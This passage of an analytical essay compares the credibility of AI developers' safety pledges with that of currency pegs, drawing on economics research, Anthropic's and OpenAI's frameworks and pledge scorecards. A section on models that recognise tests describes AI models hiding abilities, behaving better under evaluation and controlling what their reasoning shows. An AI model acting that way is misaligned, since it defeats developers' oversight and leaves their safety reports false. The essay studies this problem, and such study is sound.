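4. Workers and firms set the next round of wages and prices on the basis of that opinion, so a government they believe can keep inflation low without causing as much unemployment.

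Using the numbers from the table, suppose people initially see a 50% chance that the government is serious. If it pegs and the peg holds when a less serious government would have devalued, they learn that it is serious. If it sets a money target and inflation is exactly zero, as promised, they should raise their estimate only to 62%, because a cheating government could also have had zero inflation that year by luck.

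A serious government therefore gains from a visible target, while a less serious one is better off with a target that leaves people uncertain. Canavan and Tommasi's *Visibility and Credibility in the Political Economy of Reform* (1997) describes money targets as "noisier signals" that suit policymakers who can't carry through serious reform. Serious governments may peg even when a peg has real drawbacks, such as making it harder to respond to shocks from abroad. The argument also helps explain why so many governments peg temporarily while they bring inflation down, since a government has less need of a target that proves it is serious once people have learned that it is.

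Some governments that are serious about controlling inflation avoid currency pegs because their economies suffer frequent shocks. Choosing a money target, which is harder to check, therefore doesn't prove that a government isn't serious, and less serious governments can make the same choice without being identified. A hard-to-check promise is still a reason for suspicion, and a stronger one when an easily checked promise would have had few drawbacks for the government.

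### How long it takes to check a complicated peg

With a simple dollar peg, a trader only has to compare today's exchange rate with yesterday's. Many governments make looser promises, such as keeping the currency within a band around a central rate or pegging it to a basket, a weighted average of several foreign currencies. In *Verifiability and the Vanishing Intermediate Exchange Rate Regime*, Frankel, Schmukler and Servén (2000) worked out how much data a trader would need to check such promises.

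They treated the trader as a statistician, who verifies a basket by showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the currency follows the currencies in the basket and isn't just moving at random. The data must also fit the weights the government announced. A basket of three currencies with no band is easy to check because it takes only four observations. A band makes this harder because the currency can move within it for reasons unrelated to the basket.

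Frankel and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples for each design, using daily exchange rates from 1986 to 1999. They counted how many days passed before a trader could tell the basket from a random currency in half the samples.

| Change in design | Effect on the data needed |
|---|---|
| Three-currency basket with a 2% band | Under 100 days |
| Same basket with a 10% band | Over 500 days |
| Three currencies instead of one, with a 10% band | Over 200 extra days, about a year of trading |

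Five hundred trading days is about two years. Frankel and colleagues cite an estimate that pegs in the Western Hemisphere lasted about ten months on average, so a government could easily abandon a wide band before anyone had confirmed that the government was following it.

Frankel and colleagues also looked at Chile, which pegged the peso to the dollar with a fairly narrow band from 1982 to 1992. About 50 daily observations were generally enough for some sort of verification of that peg. In July 1992 Chile switched to a basket of 50% dollars, 30% German marks and 20% yen, with a band of 10% for most of the following years. They concluded that traders could not verify this arrangement before Chile floated the peso in 1999, even though the central bank had announced the weights.

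The central bank also published the central rate every day, so anyone could check that the peso was inside its band. But people couldn't tell from the data whether the basket made any difference, since a peso with no basket behind it might have moved in much the same way. Staying inside the band therefore revealed little, as is true of keeping any promise with so much slack.

Frankel and colleagues believe the same problem affects pegs with escape clauses, though they tested only baskets and bands. If so, a government that adds an escape clause to protect itself in a slump also makes its promise harder to check in ordinary years. They don't claim that ease of checking should decide a country's choice of system, and many countries have accepted the difficulty. In 1999, 89 of 185 economies had something between a hard peg and a free float.

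### What an announcement adds

People can't tell why an exchange rate is stable just by watching it. The Swiss franc and the German mark held fairly steady against each other in the 1980s because the two economies were closely linked and had similar monetary policies. Neither government had promised to keep the rate steady, so neither would have broken its word if the rate had moved.

Guisinger and Singer (2010), in *Exchange Rate Proclamations and Inflation-Fighting Credibility*, compared the exchange rate policies that 110 countries declared with those they followed between 1974 and 2004. Nearly a quarter of the declared pegs and more than half of the declared floats conflicted with how the currency behaved. For a typical democracy with an independent central bank, they predicted inflation of 6.6% if the government declared a peg and kept to it, and 8.4% if it kept to a peg without declaring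 it. Declaring a peg and then letting the currency move brought no measurable benefit.

Governments don't choose their announcements at random, so these figures may exaggerate the effect of announcements. A government may declare a peg just as it becomes serious about inflation, in which case inflation might have fallen anyway. If Canavan and Tommasi are right, we should expect this. Guisinger and Singer compared each country with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between countries as an explanation, but not changes in how serious a government was about inflation.

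They also found that announcing a peg helped more when people could punish a government for breaking it. Outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, a clean three-year record of keeping declared pegs was associated with inflation about 3.4 percentage points lower in democracies and 1.3 points lower in non-democracies.

An AI developer that holds back a model without having promised to is much like a government with an undeclared peg. Anthropic can still pause, but nobody can accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't, so outsiders have less reason to count on a pause next time.

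### Who can check an AI pledge

Some safety pledges are as easy to check as an exchange rate, and others are much harder than Chile's basket. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains examples of both:

| Who can check it | Example | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Six months pass without a report |
| Insiders and auditors | Maintain security controls that protect a model's weights | An employee or auditor finds a control missing |
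| Nobody, without using judgement | Make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained | Experts read the argument and disagree about it |

Outsiders can't always check whether a developer has met a deadline. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Outsiders can see when the analysis appears but not when Anthropic made that determination.

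GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic promises to maintain some measures, including security controls, whatever its competitors do. The promise on security is fairly clear because a control is either in place or it isn't, but only people with access can check it. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees. It also plans to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

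A "strong argument" is the hardest target to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment. Even reviewers who see all the evidence may disagree, and a developer that has lowered its standards can still say, perhaps sincerely, that its argument is strong.

The promises that are easiest to check are the furthest from what people care about. A developer could publish every report on time while the reports described an increasingly dangerous situation. Still, the reports give insiders something more definite to check than a general promise to be careful, because Anthropic promises to keep its future practices in line with the safeguards each report describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes.

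Canavan and Tommasi's argument gives outsiders only weak grounds for concluding that a developer with vague pledges isn't serious. A government that sets a money target has passed over an exchange rate that anyone could look up. Developers have no such public number for safety, so even the most committed one has to rely partly on judgement. It can still decide how much to redact, whether to fix its test methods in advance, and whether to attach dates to its goals. These choices are more revealing because the developer could have picked an option that outsiders can check more easily.

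### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's policy has become harder to check in at least one respect. The first version, in 2023, set some specific figures for testing, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation (trying to draw out everything a model can do) and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. An auditor with access to the records could have checked either figure.

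The 2024 version replaced these figures with general requirements. Testers must match the effort Anthropic expects from potential adversaries, and they must informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced".

Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to say exactly how large a buffer should be. These are good reasons, since a fixed figure may be wrong, and a company that had to stick to it might run worse tests. Anthropic reported a similar problem with testing every three months, which had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Still, outsiders lost a figure that was easy to check. An auditor can't easily show that a company failed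 to match the likely effort of an adversary who may not exist yet.

The threshold for automated AI research changed more often. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. After the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, having found the threshold hard to specify.

Anthropic's test for a doubling of AI progress is hard for outsiders to check. Progress must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. A trader checking Chile's basket at least knew the weights and got a new exchange rate every day, whereas someone checking this threshold has to estimate from a handful of models how fast progress would have been without AI tools.

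Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards flexibility as the basic design principle of the 2026 rewrite, so he pays less attention than usual to its exact wording. He still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does. That seems right, but outsiders cannot easily see that influence. Repeatedly redefining the threshold also makes it harder to compare a statement that a model is below it one year with a similar statement the next.

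### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A central bank can't decide that a currency trading at 9.7 cents is really trading at 10, but an AI developer interprets its own tests. The developer also still has a reason to avoid an expensive finding, though a weaker one than it had under the old pause pledge.

If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold for automated research, and the public risk report leaves out information an outside safety researcher would need, Anthropic must arrange a full external review. Its promises to delay in some competitive situations also depend on Anthropic concluding that a model crosses this threshold.

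This incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies. Staff choose which measure of progress to use, how far back to set the baseline, and how much progress to credit to automation. Each choice may be defensible, but if staff make the convenient choice whenever the call is close, a model can stay below the threshold for a long time. The risk is greatest when the evidence is as close as METR found it in 2026.

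Anthropic did declare the threshold met that November, so companies don't always act on the incentive. But it was selling shares at the time. Investors might welcome the news that AI was speeding up the company's research, and a company that misleads investors can get into legal trouble. Both were reasons to disclose, and neither will necessarily apply to the next threshold.

One remedy is to make it less disruptive for a developer to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, and that trigger milder safeguards. A developer would have less reason to resist a finding that required some extra monitoring than one that might halt its main product. If outsiders could also measure the early thresholds, they would get some indication of whether the developer was reading its results honestly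 before a model reached the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards.

### A proposal for a single public number

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure for limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Such a measure is closer to an exchange rate.

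Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A language model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

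The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of training. The losses below come from OpenAI, and the other figures follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
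|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further abilities will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* (Manheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

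A limit on perplexity is appealing because a developer can calculate a loss without deciding whether an argument is strong, and can track the figure as models improve. Pachocki also argues that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as models get better at this kind of prediction. If so, the limit could cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve but pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so a limit of 0.70 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is as if each government pegged its currency to one that only its own central bank could see.

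Manheim adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. The second model then looks much closer to a limit of 0.60. According to Manheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look more advanced than they are.

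Developers could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text. But if they published the text, models could train on it and score too well by memorising it. If they kept it secret, outsiders would have to trust whoever held it. An independent body could hold the text and test every company's models. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing evaluators inside the companies.

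Kaplan's objection about later training is harder to address. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A limit on perplexity alone would not have distinguished between them. Kaplan warns that developers who reached the limit would turn to more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

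This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which left room for other measurements. Still, every extra measurement takes away some of the simplicity that made the idea attractive. A target with more parts takes longer to check, as Frankel and colleagues found with currency baskets.

Perplexity also measures capability rather than safety. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how honest they are and how well their developers protect them from theft. However, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A falling loss may therefore be a sign that models are becoming harder to monitor.

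A limit on capability could still be useful. While it was in force, people would only need to check that nobody had exceeded it, without having to agree on what "safe" meant. They would face that question again when a developer wanted to raise the limit and had to show that monitoring had reached the required milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Someone would have to judge whether a new monitor was good enough, and the developers asking to proceed would gain a great deal from approval.

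### Models that can recognise a test

Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may notice the test. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's testing, OpenAI reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In December the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of testing. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own safety criteria, partly because models are increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

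A model that recognises a test could hide an ability and so appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed. It could also behave better than usual, making weak safeguards look adequate. In either case, the developer could report a false result without knowing it was false.

If a model can recognise tests, its developer may underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests and the model misbehaves in none of them. If the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3% of the time. Now suppose the model recognises 90 of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other ten are informative, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the model misbehaves less than 26% of the time. The developer probably doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, or which ones, so it may still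 report 3%.

Running more tests of the same kind may not help if a model recognises nearly all of them. A trader who couldn't verify a wide band after 100 days could wait another 400, but even thousands of tests that the model recognises may provide little information about what it does the rest of the time. Developers can make tests more realistic or monitor models in real use. They can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this method is becoming less reliable, and the UK institute reports that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

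Looking up an exchange rate doesn't change it. Governments sometimes post a misleading official rate and restrict who can buy dollars at that price. People then trade at a different price on a parallel market, so anyone who trades can still find the true rate. Guisinger and Singer classified countries' actual policies using records that drew on those parallel-market prices. If an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test, outsiders may have nothing like the parallel rate to compare with the test results.

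A model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary work. Perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, is probably less vulnerable to this than most measures because it is measured before the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. The thresholds in developers' frameworks depend mostly on tests of what finished models can do, and finished models have more opportunity to behave differently when tested.

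## What a track record shows

Outsiders who can't check whether a developer is keeping a pledge can still look at how it behaved in the past, as investors do with governments. Investors learn less from a kept promise if a government that cared little about it would have kept it too.

### What a kept promise teaches

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose people think a government is equally likely to be committed, meaning that it would hold its peg even in hard times, or uncommitted. A committed government always holds. A share of uncommitted governments, s, would hold as well. If the peg survives the year, then:

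chance that the government is committed = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × s)

In a calm year, perhaps 95% of uncommitted governments would keep their peg, because doing so is easy. The peg's survival that year therefore raises the probability that the government is committed only from 50% to 51%. If there is a crisis in which only 20% of uncommitted governments would keep their peg, its survival raises that probability from 50% to 83%.

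| Share of uncommitted governments that would also hold | Chance that a government that held is committed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

A long calm record adds less evidence of commitment than one might expect. If each calm year were a fresh test that 95% of uncommitted governments pass, ten of them would raise the chance that a government is committed to 63%, well below the level after one hard year. Even 63% is too high in Drazen's model, where a government that has defended its peg under given conditions will defend it again under the same conditions. If all ten calm years were identical, the last nine would add no information, and the chance would stay at 51%.

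Spain had a good record of this kind. It steered its exchange rate from 1987 and joined the European system of linked currencies in 1989. Bacchetta (1997) reports that in the early 1990s Spain's interest rate gap with Germany was shrinking, its target was gaining credibility and its reserves stood at a record high. But Spain devalued the peseta in September 1992, and twice more by the following May.

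Holding a peg under attack is much better evidence. *Speculative Attacks and Risk Management* (Pathak and Tirole, 2006) cites a study of speculative pressure in OECD countries between 1959 and 1993, in which only 21% of the episodes were failed attacks. The true share is probably higher, because quarterly data can miss an attack that a central bank repels within days. Still, most governments that are attacked don't seem to hold their pegs.

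A government that isn't committed to a peg sometimes has reasons to keep it for a while. Pathak and Tirole report that nearly 30% of governments fell within a year of devaluing, compared with 14% in a control group. They also cite evidence from Latin America that governments are about 8% more likely to stay on a peg when an election is near, and more likely to devalue once it is over. A peg that survives an election campaign is therefore weak evidence of what the government plans to do afterward. A developer that is about to sell shares or is lobbying over a bill may have a similar reason to keep its safety pledges for a few months.

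### When a costly defence weakens the next one

Passing a hard test greatly improves a government's reputation, but it may also leave the government less able to pass another. Levine, Mandilaras and Wang (2006), in *Public Debt Maturity and Currency Crises*, retell an example from Drazen and his co-author Paul Masson. A colleague who is trying to lose weight announces that he will skip dinner, and adds that he hasn't eaten for two days. He has shown plenty of willpower, but most people would now think he is more likely to eat tonight.

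Masson and Drazen (1994), in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, built this into a model of a peg:

1. A government keeps its peg in good times and devalues if unemployment rises above some threshold. A tougher government has a higher threshold, but it still has one.
2. People don't know how tough the government is. When it holds its peg despite high unemployment, they conclude that it is probably tough.
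3. Holding the peg keeps unemployment higher than a devaluation would have, and unemployment is persistent, so much of it remains the following year.
4. The government therefore starts the next year closer to its threshold, whatever that threshold is.

The second step makes the peg more credible and the fourth makes it less credible, and either effect can be larger. The numbers below are invented. People start out believing there is a 50% chance that the government is tough, and a successful defence raises this to 83%, as in the crisis above.

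| | Chance that a weak government devalues next year | Chance that a tough one does | Overall chance of devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 40% | 5% | 23% |
| After it, if unemployment falls back | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| After it, if unemployment stays high | 90% | 35% | 44% |

In the last row, people think better of the government than they did before but trust its promise less. They doubt the peg partly because the government has already defended it. Reputation and credibility are easy to confuse because they usually move together.

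Masson and Drazen tested the idea on the interest gap between France and Germany, whose currencies were linked. If reputation were all that mattered, holding firm through high unemployment should have narrowed the gap. They found support for the opposite effect, that a tough policy in one period can lower the credibility of the promise in the next. The test covers one pair of countries, and traders may have wanted more interest simply because they thought a delayed devaluation would be bigger. In *Gaining and Losing ERM Credibility* (1995), Masson applied the same two opposing effects to Britain, which had left the European system in 1992.

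Drazen describes other evidence that points the same way, from surveys of exchange-rate forecasts during Europe's crisis of 1992–93 and in Brazil between 1994 and 1998. When central banks raised overnight interest rates, forecasters tended to become more optimistic about the currency in the very near future but more pessimistic about it a year or more ahead. They seem to have believed that the authorities would defend the peg for a couple of months, and to have taken the defense itself as a bad sign. Drazen cautions that some of these results also fit other explanations.

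In Levine and colleagues' version, the burden that builds up is government debt, which a devaluation would have eroded. They studied ten emerging economies from 1993 to 2001 and sorted them by how market expectations moved after a successful defence. In Argentina, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea, a defence appeared to reassure the market. In Brazil, the Czech Republic, Poland and Thailand, the added burden appeared to matter more. The sorting assumes that the theory is right, so it can't test it, though they also found support for what the theory predicts about short-term debt. Reassuring the market also didn't guarantee that a peg would last, since Argentina's collapsed in January 2002, just after their data end.

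Drazen advises governments that toughness is worthwhile if their trouble is temporary but wasted if it is lasting. The same probably goes for an AI developer. If it pauses while rivals carry on, it permanently loses part of its lead, so its next pause will start from a weaker position and be harder to sustain. Outsiders could reasonably admire the first pause and still become less confident that there will be a second. But a developer can also use a pause to build things that last, such as better security, which make the next dangerous model easier to handle. The unemployment caused by defending a peg has no such benefit. So what a developer did during a pause matters, as well as how long the pause lasted.

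### How long pegs last

Currency pegs are often short-lived. Klein and Marion (1997), in *Explaining the Duration of Exchange-Rate Pegs*, studied 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1957 and 1991, where a peg typically lasted about ten months. According to Pathak and Tirole, they also found that a peg was more likely to end right after a change of leader. Klein and Shambaugh (2008), in *The Dynamics of Exchange Rate Regimes*, reached a less bleak conclusion using worldwide data since the 1970s. They found that pegs break frequently but many last, and that governments that abandon one often adopt another. A peg is most at risk early on, and one that survives its first couple of years has a good chance of lasting much longer.

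Pegs may grow stronger with age if people sign contracts and take on debts that depend on them. But the average risk of a peg ending would fall with age even if no peg became safer, because fragile pegs tend to end first. For example, a group of 100 new pegs might include 50 fragile ones, each with a 60% chance of ending each year, and 50 sturdy ones, each with a 10% chance.

| Year | Fragile pegs at the start | Sturdy pegs at the start | Share of all pegs that end that year |
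|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 35% |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | 25% |
| 3 | 8 | 41 | 18% |
| 4 | 3 | 36 | 14% |

Fragile pegs collapse first, so those that remain are mostly sturdy. A peg's age is therefore evidence of its sturdiness, and old pegs are usually better than new ones for the same reason that old restaurants are.

A track record is a useful guide only if the promise and whoever made it stay the same. Carmignani, Colombo and Tirelli (2005), in *Consistency Versus Credibility*, looked at 160 countries from 1974 to 2000 and found that social unrest and fragmented politics made governments more likely to break a promise to peg their currency. A government's record in quiet times may not predict how its successor will act in turbulent times.

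AI pledges are young by this standard, and developers usually change them. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. That is longer than the typical Latin American peg lasted, but the comparison overstates the pledge's durability, because traders test a peg every day, while a pause pledge requires nothing of a developer until one of its models comes close to a threshold. Most of those 29 months were calm by the definition in the first table.

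### Hong Kong and Switzerland

Hong Kong has pegged its currency since 1983 and has defended the peg against serious attacks. Drazen notes that it fought off an attack in October 1997 by letting overnight interest rates rise to several hundred percent. In August 1998, speculators returned, selling Hong Kong dollars and also betting against Hong Kong shares. If the authorities raised interest rates to protect the currency, share prices would fall and the speculators would profit anyway. The authorities responded by buying about US$15 billion of shares. The peg held, though the economy shrank by almost 6% that year.

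Few uncommitted governments would have put up with all that, so the episode belongs near the bottom of the first table. Traders have trusted the peg most of the time since then, but *How Credible Is Hong Kong's Currency Peg* (Jermann, Wei and Yue, 2026) shows that their trust can still fall steeply. The paper estimates the chance that the peg would survive the next three months from the prices of currency options, contracts that pay out if the exchange rate moves past a certain level. The estimate fell to about 69% in August 2019, when the Chinese renminbi weakened during the trade war with the United States, and to about 50% in late 2022, after sharp rises in American interest rates. It fell sharply again in the summer of 2025, when the Hong Kong authorities had to hold their currency down and then, within weeks, spent HK$86.9 billion propping it up.

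A peg that faced a 50% risk of breaking every three months would survive a full year about 6% of the time, yet Hong Kong's is still in place. Traders may have been too gloomy, or the peg may have survived by luck. Traders may also have been paying extra for insurance against a disaster they thought unlikely, which would make the 6% estimate too low. They still worried when conditions worsened, despite the peg's record of almost 40 years. That fits Masson and Drazen's view that credibility depends on circumstances as well as character.

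The estimates also depend heavily on the method. The standard formula for option prices assumes that the exchange rate follows a bell curve. But Hong Kong's rate spends most of its time near one edge of its band or the other, because that is where the authorities step in. The standard formula puts the average chance of the rate breaking through the weak edge within 90 days at 67%, which is implausibly high for a peg this old. Jermann and colleagues allow for the band and get an average of 3%. Prices in a market for the credibility of AI pledges could likewise give very different estimates depending on the method.

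Switzerland's central bank made a similar promise in September 2011. Nervous investors were buying francs, which hurt Swiss exporters, so the bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. The bank defended this floor for more than three years. On January 12, 2015, its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said that the floor had to remain the cornerstone of its policy. Three days later the bank dropped it, and the franc jumped by as much as 30% against the euro within minutes.

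The Swiss bank could always create the francs it needed to hold its currency down. Its record of successful defence therefore showed that it could continue, which nobody had much reason to doubt, but gave little evidence of whether it would want to. Each defence also made the next one less attractive. The bank bought euros and other currencies with the francs it sold, and by the end of 2014 it held about 500 billion francs' worth, roughly three-quarters of a year's Swiss output. A 10% rise in the franc would cost it some 50 billion francs. Buying more would increase its losses if it gave up later, and the European Central Bank was about to start a huge programme of money creation that would push the euro down further. Giving up early would stop the exposure from growing.

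By Bayes' rule, Danthine's statement gave no evidence about whether the bank was committed. A central bank that plans to drop its promise on Thursday will still say on Monday that it means to keep it, just as a committed bank would, because even a hint of doubt would let traders bet against it at no risk. If both kinds of bank make the same statement, the share in the first table is 100%, and the probability that the bank is committed doesn't change. This is true even if Danthine wasn't lying, since he may not have known what was coming or the decision may still have been open. An AI company's assurance that it remains committed to safety is equally uninformative, unless the company has to give something up to make it.

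### The scored record of AI pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to check whether AI companies keep their promises. It breaks the eight commitments made in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models or runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scores all 16 companies that signed. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

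The average score was 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Scores were worst on protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero and the average was 17%. (The main text of the paper gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above 66.7% the average can't be more than 20.8%.)

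A company can score low without having broken its word. Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish any. They also have good reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security would get a zero if it published nothing about it.

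The high scores have a problem too, which matters more for judging a track record. Some were for promises that were easy to keep. Every company got credit for reporting what its models can do, but companies would do that anyway because it is advertising. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they don't make any. The questions that few companies passed are probably more revealing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic got credit for its insider-threat programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. That would help a lot, since a total score gives easy and hard promises equal weight.

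The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a broader and more recent assessment in July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), ahead of OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

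The most relevant finding is that the top four companies had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI did so through their clauses about competitors. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid on its pause commitments.

There are fair objections to the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says in a statement on the institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes well beyond what the index documents. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't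 tell whether one harsh marker lowered a company's grade. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The institute says that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

These objections weaken the letter grades more than the finding about pause pledges. Whether a C+ should have been a B is a matter of taste, and a panel of AI optimists would surely have graded differently. But anyone can compare the old and new frameworks, which are public. The reviewers' biases would mainly affect borderline judgments, such as calling Google DeepMind's commitments "voided" when a friendlier reviewer might say "reworded".

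A company that withdraws a pledge before it falls due hasn't broken it, so its record stays clean. A government that moved its currency peg each time the old one became uncomfortable would also have a clean record, but nobody would lend to it on that basis. A record of kept promises is informative only if the promiser could not rewrite the promises before they were tested. When four out of four leading developers have softened the same kind of promise, the next promise of that kind will probably be softened too.

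### Three costly tests

That leaves the few occasions on which a developer did something expensive that looks like keeping a pledge. For each, the useful questions are what the action cost, whether an existing pledge required it, and whether a firm that had made no pledge would have done the same.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards its policy called AI Safety Level 3. It could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone building a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established this. The safeguards included filters that block such help and tighter security for the model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model. Filters also annoy customers by refusing some harmless questions. But Anthropic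 still released the model, and the safeguards covered a narrow set of topics that few paying customers ask about.

Anthropic's policy did require this. If the company couldn't show that a model was below the threshold, it had to have the safeguards in place. The episode is therefore one of the clearest cases of a developer accepting a burden to keep a frontier safety pledge. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the pledge with a new version of the policy, whose security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning roughly employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. There is a decent argument for the change, because such people are extremely hard to stop and a standard that no company can meet is not much use. The timing was also very convenient, like a government widening its currency's band the week before the currency would have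 left it. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard, so they can't give it full credit for meeting the new one.

Some firms would not have done as much. The AI Safety Index found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to release decisions. But a firm that cared only about money might still have added filters against weapons questions, because one terrible headline could cost it more than the computing. If half of such firms would have done so, an observer who started at even odds that the firm was committed moves to 67%. If the narrower standard made it easy enough for three-quarters of them, the observer moves only to 57%. I expect reasonable people to disagree about the share, and the published facts don't settle it.

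On August 18, 2026, along with its warning about Astra, OpenAI announced its first pause, which covered some of its reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). Its 2025 Preparedness Framework said that it should halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The evidence about Astra was still preliminary, so OpenAI acted slightly before the rule clearly applied, which counts in its favour. But it paused only part of its training, for a short time, while announcing that it would rewrite the rule, so this looks like partial compliance with a pledge it already planned to change.

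The motive for the pause is also hard to judge. After the break-in at Hugging Face, even a firm that cared nothing for its pledges would have wanted to find out what went wrong before training a more capable successor. Perhaps most such firms would have paused some of their training for two weeks. If so, the pause is evidence of ordinary prudence and should raise an observer's confidence in the pledges by only a few percentage points.

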